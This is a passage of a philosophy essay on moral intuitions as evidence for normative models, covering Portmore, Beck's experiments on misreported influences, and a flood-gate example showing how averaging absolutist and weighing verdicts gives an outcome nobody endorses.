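Portmore (2023), in *Moral Theory*, recognises only modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power as virtues in an explanation, and denies that simplicity is one. He takes our intuitions, meaning how things seem to us intellectually, as the data for moral theories. He thinks we are justified in believing that things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt. He also warns against overfitting and underfitting.

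Portmore and Hanson may disagree less than it appears. Forster and Sober argue that a model with fewer settings is better only because we can expect it to predict more accurately. Someone who values predictive power can therefore reject a pointless exception without caring about simplicity for its own sake. Portmore and Hanson do start from different presumptions about intuitions. For Portmore, we are justified in believing that the accountant's act is wrong because it seems wrong, unless something like futility thinking gives us a reason to doubt it. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, by contrast, argues that philosophers who appeal to intuitions must give reasons to trust them, even if those intuitions come from sophisticated learning.

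Experiments described in Beck's *Morals, Metaphysics and The Method of Cases* give some general grounds for doubt, because they show that people often misidentify what they are responding to. Shoppers who compared identical garments tended to prefer those on the right, but nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. In another experiment, some participants read a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel and others read it with two sections removed. Both groups reported about the same emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the full passage said that one of those sections had substantially affected them.

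Beck admits that these were not moral judgements, and the evidence bears more on our explanations of intuitions than on the intuitions themselves. Someone can be right that taking the yacht is permissible and wrong about which feature of the story convinced her. But a model builder who adds a setting for emergencies because people say the emergency persuaded them is relying on the kind of report that these experiments undermine, and so is a critic who is sure, on reflection, that his own verdict came from futility thinking.

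### Whose intuitions?

Combining people's verdicts can create a further problem if some people treat a norm as absolute and others weigh it. Suppose a flood will drown 100 people in a valley, and an engineer can open one gate, two gates, or neither. Opening one gate kills one person downstream and saves 70 of the 100. Opening both kills two downstream and saves all 100.

Half the population thinks killing is always wrong, so they would open neither gate. The other half gives a killing ten times the weight of a death they fail to prevent. A researcher asks everyone how many lives would justify killing one person. The form stops at 90, so she records 90 for the absolutists, which makes the average answer 50. The table shows the total weight of the deaths for each option, and the lowest total is best.

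| Option | Killed | Left to drown | Total at weight 10 | Total at weight 50 | Total at weight 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open neither gate | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open one gate | 1 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Open both gates | 2 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 180 |

Under the averaged model, the engineer must open one gate, which everybody thinks is wrong. The absolutists object that she kills someone, and the others object that she lets 30 people drown when she could save them at the cost of one more death. The verdict also depends on the highest number the form allowed. If the limit had been 1,000, the average would have been 505 and the verdict would have been to open neither gate.

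Fitting one person at a time avoids this. She can see from the model what her verdicts commit her to and decide whether to accept it. But one person may supply only a few dozen verdicts, with no one else's to average out her mistakes. A group is better for removing careless errors, provided the builder first checks whether its members are using the same kind of norm. If they aren't, the builder can fit absolutists and weighers separately and report how common each is. That would be a good descriptive model, but for a normative model the builder has to decide which group is right about the gates. Comparing the sizes of the groups won't settle that, and neither will leaving the absolutists out of the average, as Cook proposed.

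Experts have thought about more cases and are more likely to notice when two cases differ in an important way, but they also have theories to defend. Unger, for example, thinks the accountant behaved at least as well as the person who took the yacht. If a model builder asked for his verdict and cited it to support a norm that permits both acts, she would only be repeating his conclusion.

Judgements that survive reflection seem the best remaining data for a normative model, but it is hard to decide what counts as surviving. Comparing two cases can change people's verdicts, as it did in the footbridge experiment, but someone who compares the Yacht with the Account might end up approving of both takings or of neither. If a judgement counts as surviving only when it agrees with the model builder's favourite principle, every intuition that remains will support that principle.

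A fairer test would use each person's own standards. Before showing anyone the cases, a researcher could ask people whether it matters morally how dramatic a danger is or how visible the person in need is. She could then randomly assign them to read versions of the same story that differ only in that feature. If people say drama is irrelevant but approve of the theft much more often when a bomb threatens the victims than when measles does, they have a reason to distrust the difference in their verdicts, whatever moral theory they accept. They would still have to decide whether the dramatic version made them too lenient about theft or the dull one made them too strict.
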